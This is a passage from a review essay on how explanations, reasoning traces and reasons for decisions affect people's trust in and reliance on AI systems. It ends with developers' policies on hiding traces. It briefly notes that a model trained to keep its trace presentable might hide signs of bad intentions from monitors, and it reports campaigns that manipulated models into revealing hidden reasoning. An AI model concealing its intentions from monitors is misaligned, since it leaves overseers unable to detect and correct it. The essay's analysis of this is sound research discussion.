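For demand like this, which varies around a constant level, the average is the best forecast. Participants who followed the advice completely would have had an average error of only 66 units. The group that understood the method best used it least and made the worst forecasts.

Participants in the second and third groups also rated whether the method was too simple or too complex for the task. Each step towards "too simple" on a seven-point scale went with a drop of about 15 percentage points in the weight they gave the advice. Thinking it too complex made no difference. In the published version, Lehmann, Haubitz and colleagues (2022) report a set of experiments and call this pattern a plateau curve, in which use of advice rises until people think the method is complex enough, then levels off. The team had found in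 *Keep It Mystic?* (2020) that explaining a simple, optimal algorithm reduced both the use of its advice and participants' performance.

People do not seem to foresee that an explanation can make them less likely to follow an algorithm's advice. Haubitz and colleagues asked 450 operations management students whether they would want to know how an algorithm that advised them worked, and 95% said yes. But in an exercise on choosing spare parts to stock, students who received an explanation of a simple algorithm followed its advice less often than students who didn't, even though the advice was optimal.

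The explanations changed how much people relied on the advice, even though the advice was equally good in every group. The description of the neural network brought people closer to the right level of reliance, but a description of an equally complicated but useless network might have had the same effect. A developer who cared only about getting people to use a system could exploit this by choosing the more impressive of two equivalent methods. For the same reason, an honest statement that a skin-lesion app bases its results mainly on how dark a spot is might put users off, even if the app's record is excellent.

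### Better understanding without more trust

A few sentences or coloured words may not teach people how a system works. In *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019) directly tested how well people understood an algorithm that rated applicants to a master's programme. The algorithm added up weighted scores for 15 attributes, such as test results and grades. The researchers assigned each of 199 participants to one of four explanations or to a plain list of the attributes.

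Two of the explanations were interactive, so participants could change an applicant's details and see how this affected the decision. The other two showed fixed examples. One explanation of each type also had a bar chart showing how much each attribute contributed to the decision. Participants then answered 12 questions about what the algorithm would do.

Participants who saw only the list got 4.6 questions right on average. The interactive explanation raised the average by 2.9 with the chart and by 2.3 without it. Fixed examples with the chart raised it by 1.3, while those without the chart made no reliable difference. Participants spent five to seven minutes longer with the interactive explanations than with the list.

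Trust hardly changed, with no explanation raising it by more than 0.24 points over the plain list on a seven-point scale. The margin of error was about half a point in either direction, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Participants' comments suggest why trust didn't rise more. Some were uneasy about a machine making the final decision at all, or thought it would miss exceptional cases. Others wanted to make their case to a person. Knowing how the machine weighed test scores did not address these objections. To test understanding, the researchers had also hidden the names of three attributes in all five groups, which made a few participants distrust the machine.

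*How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI* (Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert, 2019) varied both the accuracy of a classifier and its explanations. The 286 participants included in the analysis first judged whether each of 15 tweets was offensive, then judged the same tweets again with the classifier's verdict beside each one. Depending on the group, the classifier was right 97%, 76% or 3% of the time.

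Some participants saw four highlighted words in each tweet, presented as the reasons for the classifier's verdict. These were either the words that had most influenced the verdict or words picked at random. To check that the first kind was faithful, Papenmeier and colleagues gave the classifiers only the highlighted words. The faithful highlights produced the original verdict at least 97% of the time, compared with 72% to 77% for the random ones. The table shows average scores on a trust questionnaire.

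| Accuracy of classifier | No explanation | Faithful highlights | Random highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 76% | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| 3% | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

The classifier's accuracy affected trust more than the explanations did, and none of the explanations increased stated trust. Random highlights lowered it for the moderately accurate classifier. Even faithful highlights lowered it for the most accurate one, perhaps because the words that matter statistically to a classifier are not those a person would choose.

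This design comes close to Jacovi and Miller's test of warranted trust. Trust was higher for more accurate classifiers, but explanations did not strengthen this link. Average trust was 1.0 lower for the worst classifier than for the best without explanations, and 0.8 lower with faithful ones. Participants had already judged the same tweets themselves, so they could see how often the classifier was wrong, but a patient who cannot diagnose a mole could not check a classifier this way.

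### Reasons for official decisions

The experiments so far mostly disclosed something about a mechanism. Public authorities more often give reasons, which have had more consistent effects. De Fine Licht, Naurin and colleagues described to participants how representatives had made decisions in schools, and measured whether participants accepted the procedure. Decision-makers who met behind closed doors could increase their legitimacy by carefully justifying the decision afterwards. Making the whole process public increased legitimacy more than this only when the decision-makers' behaviour almost met the standards of democratic theory. This supports de Fine Licht and de Fine Licht's later argument for justifying AI decisions, although the decision-makers in the experiment were human.

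Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, compared human and automated decisions directly. Their 4,250 participants, chosen to represent the German population, read about a refugee's request to move to another city, a mother's application for a daycare place and a student's application to a master's programme. Each participant saw official letters with one of five kinds of reason. In the daycare case, where the authority turned the mother down, these were:

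- no reason
- a statement that the authority had followed the "applicable regulations"
- the general rule, which took account of the capacity of the daycare centres
- the rule, plus the cause of the refusal: the centres she had chosen had no free places
- the rule, plus a counterfactual: she could have had an offer if she had considered centres further away

Half the participants saw letters signed by an official, and the others saw letters stating that the decision was fully automated. All rated fairness on a seven-point scale. The table shows how much each kind of reason raised the rating across the three cases, compared with giving no reason.

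| Reason | Human decision | Automated decision |
|---|---|---|
| "Applicable regulations" | +0.39 | +0.30 |
| General rule | +0.34 | +0.48 |
| Rule and counterfactual | +0.74 | +1.10 |
| Rule and cause | +0.82 | +1.22 |

People rated automated decisions as less fair than human ones, whatever reasons the letter gave. The difference was about 0.2 points when the letter explained the individual case and at least 0.47 points when it didn't. In the refugee and student cases, there was no statistically detectable difference when the letter gave individual reasons.

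It is more troubling that the "applicable regulations" sentence made decisions seem fairer, because it contains no information. Any authority should follow the rules. In the university case, the sentence worked as well as the individual reasons when a human had decided. Henning and Langenbach wrote the letters themselves, and no algorithm decided anything. Participants could not check whether the stated cause was the real one, so a plausible false reason would probably have worked as well. The results show what makes a decision seem fair to onlookers, but people who are refused themselves might be harder to satisfy.

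*Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) compared how trust changed when people got an explanation of an official decision and when the algorithm was accessible. In one scenario the government refused a visa, and in the other it suspected someone of welfare fraud. Explanations increased trust more than access did, but the effects varied between the scenarios. Researchers rarely repeat each other's disclosure experiments, but Fang and colleagues repeated this one in 2025, and FORRT's atlas of replications classes their result as mixed. Explanations again increased trust, but so did access, which suggests that some people value being able to inspect an algorithm even if they also get an explanation.

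### Stated trust and behaviour

In 2026, researchers were still finding that disclosure can change what people say about a system without changing how they use it. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) built a tool for scientists who ask a language model about research papers. It splits the model's answer into separate claims, matches each one to evidence in the papers, and marks claims that have no support. It also lists relevant claims that the answer left out. The tool shows users which parts of an answer they can justify, without revealing how the model works internally.

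The researchers tested it on 26 scientists and engineers at the US space agency NASA. Each edited two texts of about 300 words that a language model had written about studies of Mars missions. For one text they had PaperTrail, and for the other they had an ordinary interface with links to passages in the papers. Average trust in the model was 3.68 out of 7 with PaperTrail and 4.22 with the ordinary interface. Reliance was the share of the model's text that survived editing:

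reliance = 1 − (number of words changed / length of the longer version)

The scientists trusted the model less with PaperTrail but kept about as much of its text. The measure of how much they kept was 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 without, a difference that chance could easily produce.

Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that learning to use the tool may have taken up the time needed for editing. Participants had been told to aim for about 20 minutes per task, and they rated PaperTrail as harder to use. The measure of reliance is also crude. Correcting the one false number in a text is the most important edit, but it would hardly change the score. The study therefore shows only that lower trust did not lead participants to rewrite more, not that they left the errors in.

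Papenmeier and colleagues had found an even sharper mismatch between stated trust and behavior. Faithful highlights lowered people's stated trust in the classifier that was 97% accurate but made them more willing to follow its mistakes. When it contradicted a correct answer they had already given, they switched to its answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for people who saw no highlights. These figures are uncertain because each participant had only one chance to switch this way with the best classifier, and the researchers want others to validate the measure.

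Disclosure also affects the people a system judges. *From Opacity to Transparency*, published in *Information Systems Research*, reports eight studies of job interviews. Interviewees felt more stress and presented themselves more deceptively when an algorithm assessed them than when a person did. Making the algorithmic assessment transparent reduced both to nearly the levels seen with a human assessor. At least in interviews, this is evidence against the fear that people who know how a system judges them will mainly use that knowledge to game it.

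Transparency for interviewees made interviews more honest, but this did not fully carry over into better assessments. Human assessors who could see the AI's scores still relied too much on them and too little on their own judgment, even though the scores did not distinguish honest answers from deceptive ones.

### Why the results differ

People's expectations of an output explain more of these results than the amount of detail does. People want to know why an output surprised them, but when a system already agrees with them, an explanation adds little and may reveal a flaw, as it did for satisfied users of the E-meter. The accurate tweet classifier fits this pattern too, since its verdicts nearly always matched what people thought and explanations could only complicate that impression.

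In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (2026), Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues asked 218 people to rate job applicants with an AI system's help. People trusted the system less when its scores violated their expectations. Explanations did not make bad scores more surprising, though the researchers had expected them to help people notice wrong outputs. People who saw explanations also stayed closer to the wrong scores, so an explanation can settle a user's doubts even when those doubts are right.

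People also have expectations about methods, which may be why the forecasters were impressed by a neural network but not by an average. Such expectations could have contributed to Kizilcec's result too, because the medium message named a sophisticated-sounding algorithm. The disappointed learners might have trusted the grading less if the message had described a plain average. However, the admissions algorithm in Cheng and colleagues' study was also simple, and trust did not fall when people learned how it worked. They may have expected no more than a weighted sum of grades and test scores. Or they may have trusted the algorithm as much as before but been less willing to follow it, and the study did not measure that willingness.

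The kind of information also matters. A refused applicant can learn from a cause or a counterfactual what stood in her way. People can compare raw marks and coloured words with their own opinion, and may disagree with them. These kinds of information don't belong on a single scale from less to more disclosure. The claim that a medium amount is best depends on such a scale, and the grading experiment didn't have one, because its third message added a different kind of information.

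A fair test would vary the amount of one kind of information, for example disclosing the three, ten or fifty most important factors in a decision. It would include good and bad versions of the system, and record both what people say about the system and whether they follow it. If a medium amount produced the most trust in both versions, disclosing that amount would help developers get people to accept a system without helping users know when to rely on it.

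## Experiments on whether people read explanations correctly

Most of the disclosure experiments measured whether an explanation changed people's trust or behaviour, but few checked what people thought the explanation meant. A user may follow or reject a system's advice because of something that wasn't in the explanation.

*Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur et al., 2020) found that data scientists often misused tools meant to show how a model works. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021) found that seeing inside a model made some of its errors harder to notice. *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept a system's advice, whether the advice was right or wrong.

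These findings could come from three failures. Readers may not understand the explanation, they may understand it but draw a conclusion it doesn't support (over-reading), or they may judge the reasoning by whether they agree with the answer. Clearer presentation can help readers who don't understand the explanation, but it may not reduce over-reading, and it could make a bad argument more persuasive.

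### Reasoning traces that are hard to follow

A reasoning trace can be long even when the problem is easy. In *RETRACE*, Felder, Miller and colleagues (2025) gave 18 people traces that the model DeepSeek-R1 had written for three problems. One problem was to find how many clips Natalia sold in total if she sold 48 in April and half as many in May. About 65% of the steps in the trace for this problem checked or refined earlier steps.

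Each participant read one of three traces as plain text and explored the other two in interactive diagrams, which grouped the steps into phases and summarised each phase. Participants then described the model's strategy, and two researchers scored the descriptions from 0 to 2 without knowing which version the person had seen. The median score was 1 for plain text, which one participant compared to a book without chapters, and 1.5 for each kind of diagram.

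The diagrams did not help people judge whether the model's answer was correct. Seventeen of the 18 participants judged correctly with plain text, and 16 and 17 did so with the two diagrams. The problems were easy enough for participants to check, so there was little room for improvement. Most participants said that understanding the trace made them more confident, but some said they became more doubtful when they saw the model check itself repeatedly.

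In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (September 2026), Lim, Shin and Hong tested whether people could find mistakes in reasoning that a model had written in different formats. They had GPT-5 solve the same problems in six formats, kept only the problems it solved correctly in all six, and planted a single error in some of the solutions. They recruited the 50 participants through announcements in university classes.

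| Format | Participants who preferred it | Correct solutions they flagged as wrong | Planted errors they located |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Most common result of several attempts | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
| Plan, then solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| Series of smaller questions | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| General template, then solution | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

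The format with a plan was the most popular, but participants located only 57% of the errors in it. When asked which format best supported critical evaluation, they most often chose the series of smaller questions, which produced the most false alarms.

These percentages come from few judgments, because each participant checked each format only once. A rate of 7.7% would be two false alarms in 26 correct solutions, and 20.8% would be five in 24. Lim and colleagues do not report significance tests for their main results. Chance is less likely to explain the difference in locating errors, which by the same calculation was 21 of 22 with plain steps and 12 of 21 with a plan. But the planted errors may have been easier to spot in some formats than in others.

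Participants also disagreed about which step led most directly to the answer. On a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement, agreement ranged from 0.11 to 0.37 across the six formats. Some of the disagreement may come from the question participants were asked, since several steps can reasonably be considered decisive.

### Conclusions that an explanation does not support

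People who over-read an explanation don't feel lost, so they have no reason to ask for help. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, interviewed nine people without training in machine learning about a model that scored applications for a higher credit-card limit. The participants saw three explanations of one applicant's score, one at a time:

- a SHAP chart, which showed how much each input had raised or lowered the score
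- a counterfactual, which showed changes to the inputs that would have produced a better score
- a set of curves, each showing how the score would change if one input varied and the others stayed the same.

For each explanation, the interviewers asked which inputs had affected the score most, whether a particular input had helped or hurt, whether increasing it would raise the score, and what the applicant could change to reach a score of 50. None of the explanations gave enough information to answer all four questions, but participants rarely said so.

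Four participants assumed that if an input had lowered the score in the SHAP chart, the applicant should increase it. Günther and colleagues had shown that such readings can be false. Seven participants thought the inputs in the smallest counterfactual change were the ones that had mattered most to the original score. All nine judged importance from the shape or steepness of the curves. But an applicant with an average payment record might have a steep curve for that input because paying more reliably would help a lot, even though the record had barely moved the current score away from the average.

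The interviewers then showed participants all three explanations, which together answered every question. Participants tended to keep using the one they liked and treat the others as confirmation. One person could not understand the SHAP chart and relied on the curves for everything. An ordinary chatbot that answered each question by showing a suitable explanation did not reliably correct participants either, and it never told them that their earlier reading was wrong.

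Xuan and colleagues therefore built a chatbot that first tells users why the explanation on the screen cannot answer their question, then shows one that can. The limits it states resemble those on an explanation card, but they appear when a user's question makes them relevant. In an online study, 316 people saw either SHAP charts or curves, with no chatbot, a version that only stated the limits, or the full version. They all then answered ten questions without the chatbot. For six of these, the right response was "cannot tell from this explanation". The table shows how often participants gave that response on those six.

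| Help during practice | SHAP chart | Curves |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot that stated the limits | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Chatbot that stated the limits and showed another explanation | 65.7% | 60.6% |

Dialogue can correct over-reading, at least for a short time, if it directly addresses the mistaken inference. But even with the full chatbot, participants over-read the explanation on more than a third of these questions.

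Practice might account for part of the improvement. Chatbot users had to ask at least ten questions, and the explanation could not answer about three-quarters of the questions they asked, so they may have learned that "cannot tell" is often right. But that would not explain why they also did better on questions the explanation did answer. On those, accuracy for the SHAP chart rose from 67.6% to 80.4% with the full chatbot. The evidence that an ordinary chatbot fails to correct people comes only from the nine interviews, because the online study did not include one.

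People who used the limits-only chatbot rated the SHAP chart as less detailed than people who saw the chart without a chatbot. The full chatbot removed this effect. The study did not measure trust, but a developer who wants satisfied users could see the lower rating as a reason not to disclose limits.

The groups did not differ reliably in how easy they found the explanations to understand. People who over-read the curves on 84% of the unanswerable questions found the explanations about as easy as people who did so on 39%. A developer who only asks users whether an explanation is clear will therefore not detect over-reading.

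### Reasoning judged by its answer

Readers can also judge a model's reasoning to be sound because they agree with its answer. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied this with 800 online workers in *Critical or Compliant?*. Each worker saw one picture with a short description of a social situation, a model's reasoning about it, and the model's verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. In some cases the researchers had removed a necessary step from the reasoning, inserted a contradiction or added an invented detail.

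Participants had to say whether the reasoning contained an error. They flagged 69% of the contradictions and 66% of the invented details, but only 39% of the missing steps. They also flagged 16% of the reasoning that had no planted error. Half of the verdicts matched the label in a published set of moral judgments, and half contradicted it. The table shows how often participants reported an error in each case.

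| Reasoning | Verdict matched the label | Verdict contradicted the label |
|---|---|---|
| No planted error | 4% | 27% |
| Missing step | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% |
| Invented detail | 51% | 78% |

Participants reported more errors in every kind of reasoning when the verdict was wrong by this standard, but they were not much better at telling flawed reasoning from sound reasoning. They flagged contradictory reasoning 51 points more often than sound reasoning when the verdict was right, and 55 points more often when it was wrong. For reasoning with missing steps, the difference was 27 points with a right verdict and 21 with a wrong one.

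Some of that suspicion was reasonable, because any argument for a wrong verdict has a flaw, even if the researchers did not plant one. It is more worrying that participants missed almost half of the contradictions and more than two-thirds of the missing steps when the verdict was right. Readers who already accept an answer, or have no opinion about it, lack the clue that made others suspicious.

Participants who missed a planted error gave the model an average trust rating of 3.12 out of 7, close to the 3.23 for reasoning with no planted error. Those who reported an error gave it an average of 1.99. People seem to care about flaws when they notice them. Park and colleagues note that their results do not show that agreeing with a verdict makes people read less carefully.

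Participants' difficulty spotting missing steps matters to anyone who shortens an internal account. Some participants may have thought the missing step too obvious to mention. But missing steps were also the most common error in reasoning that the researchers collected from six models. When they asked the same models to check the reasoning from the experiment, the models caught only 30% to 68% of the missing steps. In a further test, a prompt that targeted omissions raised detection to 90% but also led to false alarms on half of the error-free reasoning.

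The wording of the reasoning also affected how often participants reported errors. They did so in 50.4% of cases when it used cautious words such as "might", 47.0% when the tone was neutral, and 40.5% when it used phrases such as "without doubt". These averages are low enough that they must include reasoning without errors, so a confident tone may have prevented some false alarms as well as hiding real errors. Tone hardly affected trust ratings, so a developer who tracked only trust would not have noticed its effect on error reports.

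### Explanations of answers that users cannot check

Many users turn to an explanation because they cannot judge the answer. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (May 2026), Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati recreated this situation with 125 high-school graduates, using problems from a competitive entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. Participants knew enough mathematics, physics and chemistry to follow an explanation, but usually not enough to solve the problem.

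Each participant saw eight problems with answers from DeepSeek-R1, half of them wrong. They had to decide whether each answer was correct, and they earned 25 cents for every correct decision. The researchers divided them at random into five groups of 25, which saw:

- the answer alone
- the answer and the full reasoning trace
- the answer and a summary of the trace, written by another model
- the answer and a one-sided explanation, for which the researchers told a different model to explain why the answer was correct
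- the answer and a two-sided explanation, in which a model argued both for and against it.

Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong:

false trust = wrong answers judged correct / all answers judged correct

It is also useful to know what share of the wrong answers people accepted. This follows from two other figures in the paper. Because half of the answers were wrong, accuracy is the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected. Therefore:

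wrong answers accepted = 1 + right answers accepted − 2 × accuracy

| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Accuracy | Wrong answers accepted | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.9% | 53.8% | 1 + 0.609 − 1.076 = 53% | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 76.0% | 60.4% | 1 + 0.760 − 1.208 = 55% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 64.6% | 56.2% | 1 + 0.646 − 1.124 = 52% | 43.6% |
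| One-sided explanation | 75.0% | 58.3% | 1 + 0.750 − 1.166 = 58% | 43.9% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 60.4% | 1 + 0.677 − 1.208 = 47% | 40.9% |

(The paper also gives its own figures for wrong answers accepted, which differ from these by at most 1.2 percentage points.)

False trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, can fall even when people accept more wrong answers. Out of 100 right and 100 wrong answers, the group with traces would accept 76 right ones and 55 wrong ones, so 42% of the answers it accepted would be wrong. The group with the answer alone would accept 61 right ones and 53 wrong ones, so 47% would be wrong. The paper's introduction states that traces increased false trust compared with the answer alone, but its table shows that they reduced it. Palod and colleagues suggest that false trust was highest with the answer alone because participants knew too little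 to judge an answer by itself.

They conclude that traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative". An explanation that only persuades should raise acceptance of right and wrong answers by about the same amount. Compared with the answer alone, the trace raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and of wrong answers by 2, while the one-sided explanation raised acceptance by 14 and 5 points. The gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers was 8 points with the answer alone, 17 with the one-sided explanation, and 21 with either the trace or the two-sided explanation. On these figures, the trace was as informative as the two-sided explanation, and the two also tied on accuracy.

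The paper's significance tests do not settle the matter, because they all compare another group with the two-sided group, and none compares the trace with the answer alone. People with two-sided explanations judged more accurately than people with the answer alone (p = 0.032) and accepted fewer wrong answers than people with one-sided explanations (p = 0.017). There was no reliable difference between the trace and the two-sided explanation in accuracy (p = 0.933) or in wrong answers accepted (p = 0.139). The paper reports twelve such tests of people's judgments, and neither positive result would survive a strict correction for that many, which would require p to be below about 0.004.

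Assuming every judgment is independent, the published rates allow a rough comparison between showing the trace and showing the answer alone. The trace probably raised acceptance of right answers by 2 to 28 percentage points. It could plausibly have changed acceptance of wrong answers by anything from a 12-point fall to a 16-point rise. The experiment therefore cannot rule out that traces mislead people, but it better supports the view that they help a little.

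After each judgment, participants said whether the text had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They said yes for 83% of the one-sided explanations, 72% of the two-sided ones, 64% of the summaries and 57% of the traces. The model that wrote the one-sided explanations had seen only the question and the answer, so its text could justify the answer but contained no information about how DeepSeek-R1 had reached it. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the traces itself, though traces do not always reflect how a model reached its answer.

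The strongest evidence for the paper's view comes from these ratings. Participants accepted 87% of the answers whose traces they called helpful, and only 56% of those judgments were correct. They accepted 36% of the answers whose traces they called unhelpful, and 67% of those judgments were correct. But they rated the trace after judging the answer, so they may have called it helpful because they had already accepted the answer, which would be another case of judging the reasoning by the answer.

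### Arguments for and against

The two-sided explanations contained less real criticism than their name suggests. For one correctly solved integral, the model's argument against the answer listed mistakes that someone might make, such as misapplying a symmetry rule, because the solution itself contained no mistakes to identify.

Such generic doubts may still have been useful. Participants who saw two-sided explanations accepted 57% of all answers, the same share as those who saw only the answer, while those who saw traces or one-sided explanations accepted about 65%. Perhaps the objections offset the general persuasiveness of a fluent argument, while the case in favour still helped people recognise some right answers.

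Whether a two-sided explanation is better than a trace depends on how often the system is right. People judged answers equally well with either when half of the answers were wrong. If the system were right 95% of the time and people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, people with traces would judge correctly about 74% of the time and people with two-sided explanations about 67%, because most of the answers the second group doubted would be right. Two-sided explanations could still be preferable where accepting a wrong answer is very dangerous, such as when the system calls a melanoma harmless, if their apparent advantage in helping people catch errors is real.

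The two-sided explanation also showed no sign of protecting the users who most need protection, and it may instead help those who need it less. Among participants who said they could not solve the problem, accuracy was 58.9% with the trace and 56.7% with the two-sided explanation, and false trust was slightly lower with the trace. The two-sided explanation did better among those who thought they could solve the problem with more time. These differences are small.

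A warning about a specific weakness gives users more to act on. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) showed 21 online workers pairs of short answers to the same question, with one answer in each pair deliberately made worse. At first, the workers trusted the better answer more in 84 of 300 comparisons. After they saw truthful notes about each answer's sources, the support for its claims or the aspects of the topic it covered, the number rose to 165.

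However, a note that an answer "has no traceable origin" is close to an instruction to reject that answer, and the workers might have followed false notes just as readily. Six of the workers also completed 60% of the tasks. Some workers commented that they still preferred the worse answer because it was clearer or more practical, and others that sources were irrelevant to a matter of opinion.

### Experts and long use

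The participants in these experiments were mostly students, recent school leavers and online workers, and they used the explanations for a few minutes to an hour and a half. Experts could do better or worse, depending on their field. The physicians in Xu and colleagues' study resisted mistakes that misled lay people, while the data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' study misused explanation tools despite their training. A dermatologist might notice that a border described as irregular is smooth, but still misread a SHAP chart.

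Extra text could also distract people who already know the answer. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, participants who said they immediately knew the answer judged correctly 80% of the time with the model's answer alone and 64% with the trace. But they judged correctly 79% of the time with the summary, and these subgroups are too small to support a conclusion about experts.

Laboratory tasks also encourage people to look for errors. Park and colleagues asked participants whether the reasoning contained an error, and Palod and colleagues paid participants for judging correctly, but app users get neither prompt nor payment. Half of the answers in the second experiment were wrong, and few people would keep using a product that failed so often. When mistakes are rare, users may stop checking for them.

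People who use a system for a long time can learn things about it that they could not learn in a single session. A dermatologist who works with a classifier for a year will see the laboratory results for many of the moles it assessed, and may learn which explanations tend to accompany its mistakes. Or she may stop reading the explanations after the first month. To find out which happens, researchers would have to follow the same users for a long time and record which explanations they opened, which outputs they accepted and which of those outputs turned out to be wrong.

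## What products and the law tell users

Developers have had to decide what to show users without waiting for long-term studies, starting in the 1970s, when programs began to give medical advice. Companies that sell language models have faced the same question since 2024, and the largest have mostly replaced the full reasoning trace with a summary. European law leaves companies less choice when a system's output decides something important about a person, such as whether they can get credit.

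### Printed rules and rebuilt explanations

Edward Shortliffe and colleagues at Stanford University built MYCIN in the 1970s to advise doctors on serious bacterial infections. It was an expert system, a program that applies if-then rules collected from specialists. Under one rule, if a patient had a primary infection of the blood, the sample came from a normally sterile part of the body, and the bacteria had probably entered through the gut, then there was suggestive evidence (0.7 on a scale up to 1) that the bacteria were *Bacteroides*.

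MYCIN worked backwards from possible conclusions. To test for *Bacteroides*, it found the rules that could establish it, checked their conditions, and prompted the doctor for any missing fact. The doctor could type WHY to see the rule MYCIN was trying to apply, or HOW to see the rules behind a conclusion. The program really used these rules, so the printout was faithful and came close to full disclosure.

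Doctors could still find MYCIN's explanations unhelpful. One rule advised against giving tetracycline to children under eight but left out the reason, that the antibiotic stains growing teeth. MYCIN could apply the rule without this information, so its explanations could not include it. Wallis and Shortliffe (1981) built a prototype that reasoned from causal rules and used the complexity and importance of each piece of knowledge to tailor its explanations to different kinds of user.

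Wick and Thompson (1992), in *Reconstructive expert system explanation*, made a more radical proposal. They thought that a trace of a program's steps suited the engineers who maintained it far better than its end users. A good explanation often has to reorganise the reasoning and add information to it, so they treated explaining as a separate problem:

1. The expert system reaches its conclusion in the usual way.
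2. A second process, the explainer, takes the conclusion and some of the original reasoning.
3. The explainer uses further knowledge of the subject to find a path from the facts to the conclusion that the user can follow.

Such an explainer might have replaced a printout of a dozen MYCIN rules with this explanation, "The patient recently had bowel surgery. *Bacteroides* lives in the gut and can enter the blood during such an operation." A doctor could judge this quickly, even if the surgery had played no part in MYCIN's reasoning.

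*Reconstructive Integrated Explanation of Lathe Production Plans* (Kühn and Birk, 1993) describes a program that justified plans for machining parts by rebuilding possible lines of reasoning, without using a trace of the planner's actual reasoning. Users therefore could not assume that the stated reasons had produced the plan. If the planner had reached a sound plan through a faulty rule, nobody would have discovered the fault from the explanation.

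In the study by Xu and colleagues, GPT-4V similarly explained another network's verdicts on moles. An explainer that relies on a fixed body of checked knowledge may be unable to justify a wrong verdict, and that failure would warn the user. But a language model told to explain a verdict will usually produce an explanation, even if the verdict is wrong.

### Which developers show reasoning traces

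A reasoning trace looks like MYCIN's printout, but the model may not have reached its answer by the steps it wrote down. Developers' policies on showing traces have changed quickly.

| Model | Released | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | September 2024 | A summary in ChatGPT, and at first nothing to developers |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | The full trace |
| Claude 4 models | May 2025 | A summary |
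| OpenAI gpt-oss | August 2025 | The full trace |
| OpenAI GPT-5.5 | 2026 | A summary, if the developer asks for one |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | A summary, if the developer asks for one |

Developers, meaning people who build software on a model through its API (the interface that lets one program use another), paid for all of o1's reasoning. But according to *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent*, they didn't receive even the summary that ChatGPT users saw.

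Anthropic provided full reasoning traces with Claude 3.7 Sonnet but withdrew them with the Claude 4 models, according to *Differences in thinking across model versions*, an AWS guide for customers who use Claude through Amazon. Anthropic at first expected to condense only the longest traces, about 5% of them. Customers who wanted a Claude 4 model's full reasoning could ask their account team, according to AWS's *Extended thinking*.

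By late November 2026, no display setting in Anthropic's API returned a model's raw reasoning trace. Anthropic's developer guide, *Thinking*, explains that recent models return an empty reasoning field by default. Developers can request a summary, which a different model writes. Several of the models may also refuse requests to write out their internal reasoning in the answer.

OpenAI has a similar policy for the models it runs itself. According to its *Reasoning models*, as it stood in mid-2026, developers get summaries only on request, and some must first verify their organisation. In one sample response, 1,024 of the 1,186 tokens (pieces of words) that the developer pays for are hidden reasoning. In another, someone asks for the capital of France, and the summary describes the model recognising an easy question, considering adding something about the city's history and culture, and deciding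 to be brief. The summary is easy to read but does not explain how the model arrived at "Paris", and the raw trace might not either.

Traces remain available for many open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Felder and colleagues, like Palod and colleagues, used one of these models, DeepSeek-R1, which let them show participants complete traces. OpenAI also lets people read the traces of its open-weight model. *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains to developers how to return them and adds that OpenAI's hosted models will not offer this for now. Whether a user can see a trace therefore depends partly on who runs the model.

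### Safety, competition and user experience

In *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison quotes OpenAI as weighing user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the reasoning when it decided not to show users o1's raw chain of thought.

OpenAI wants to monitor traces for signs of bad intentions. If the company trained the model to keep its trace presentable, the model might learn to leave those signs out while still acting on the intentions. But without such training, a trace can contain material that OpenAI doesn't want customers to see, so the company decided to hide it. O'Neill similarly argued that people write blander reports when they know the public will read them. The argument about monitoring doesn't make hiding the only option, however, since a company could show users an unpolished trace and warn them about it.

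In 2026 the companies wrote more about distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes reasoning traces as a prime target for copying. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) argues that the copied models lack equally strong safeguards and could help people cause serious harm in biology and cybersecurity. It also objects that copying lets other companies imitate leading models for a fraction of the cost.

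OpenAI takes a similar position. Its *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, from September 2026, describes an operation that manipulated its models into reproducing their hidden reasoning. *Combatting adversarial distillation*, which OpenAI published two months later, presents protecting exact reasoning traces as a matter of cybersecurity.

Full traces appear to be more useful than summaries to someone copying a model. In Anthropic's own tests, models trained on full traces from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on a programming benchmark, while models trained on summaries scored 71.8%, according to *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a Chinese news report by 许 on the company's announcement. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O’Shei, 2026) reports that OpenAI found the same pattern in coding and defensive security.

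These results support hiding traces for safety or competitive reasons equally well, because a trace that helps a rival build a dangerous model also helps it build a good one. The companies' statements can't show which motive mattered more. Anthropic reports that it gave up meaningful revenue by turning copiers away, but it also had a commercial interest in stopping them.

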